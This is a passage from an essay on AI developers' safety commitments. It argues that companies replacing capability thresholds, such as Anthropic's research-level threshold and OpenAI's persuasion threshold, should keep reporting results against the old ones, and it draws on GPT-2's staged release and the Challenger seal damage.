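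The proposal does show how much people's expectations have shifted. If a company would have been horrified in 2020 by a result that it now mentions in passing, it should be able to say what it has learned since. Sometimes it can, as OpenAI could with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce convincing false news, then released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A commitment from early 2019 to halt at that level of ability would have stopped the field at a model that turned out to do little harm.

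But an imaginary commitment is also easy to adjust. People have to guess what they would have written, and they do so after seeing the results, so the exercise necessarily fails the timing test. Someone who wants a pause will imagine a stricter promise than someone who doesn't. The suggested halt also has no end date, and could last indefinitely if researchers never agreed.

Commitments that companies actually wrote are better evidence, and the old versions are still available. A company that replaces a threshold could keep reporting for a year or two whether its models meet the old one, without having to act on the result. If Anthropic had done this with its lower research level, readers would know whether a model had since become able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. If OpenAI had done it with persuasion, readers would know how o3 scored. NASA's managers might have found it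 harder to accept the damage to Challenger's seals if every review had begun with the original expectation of no damage.
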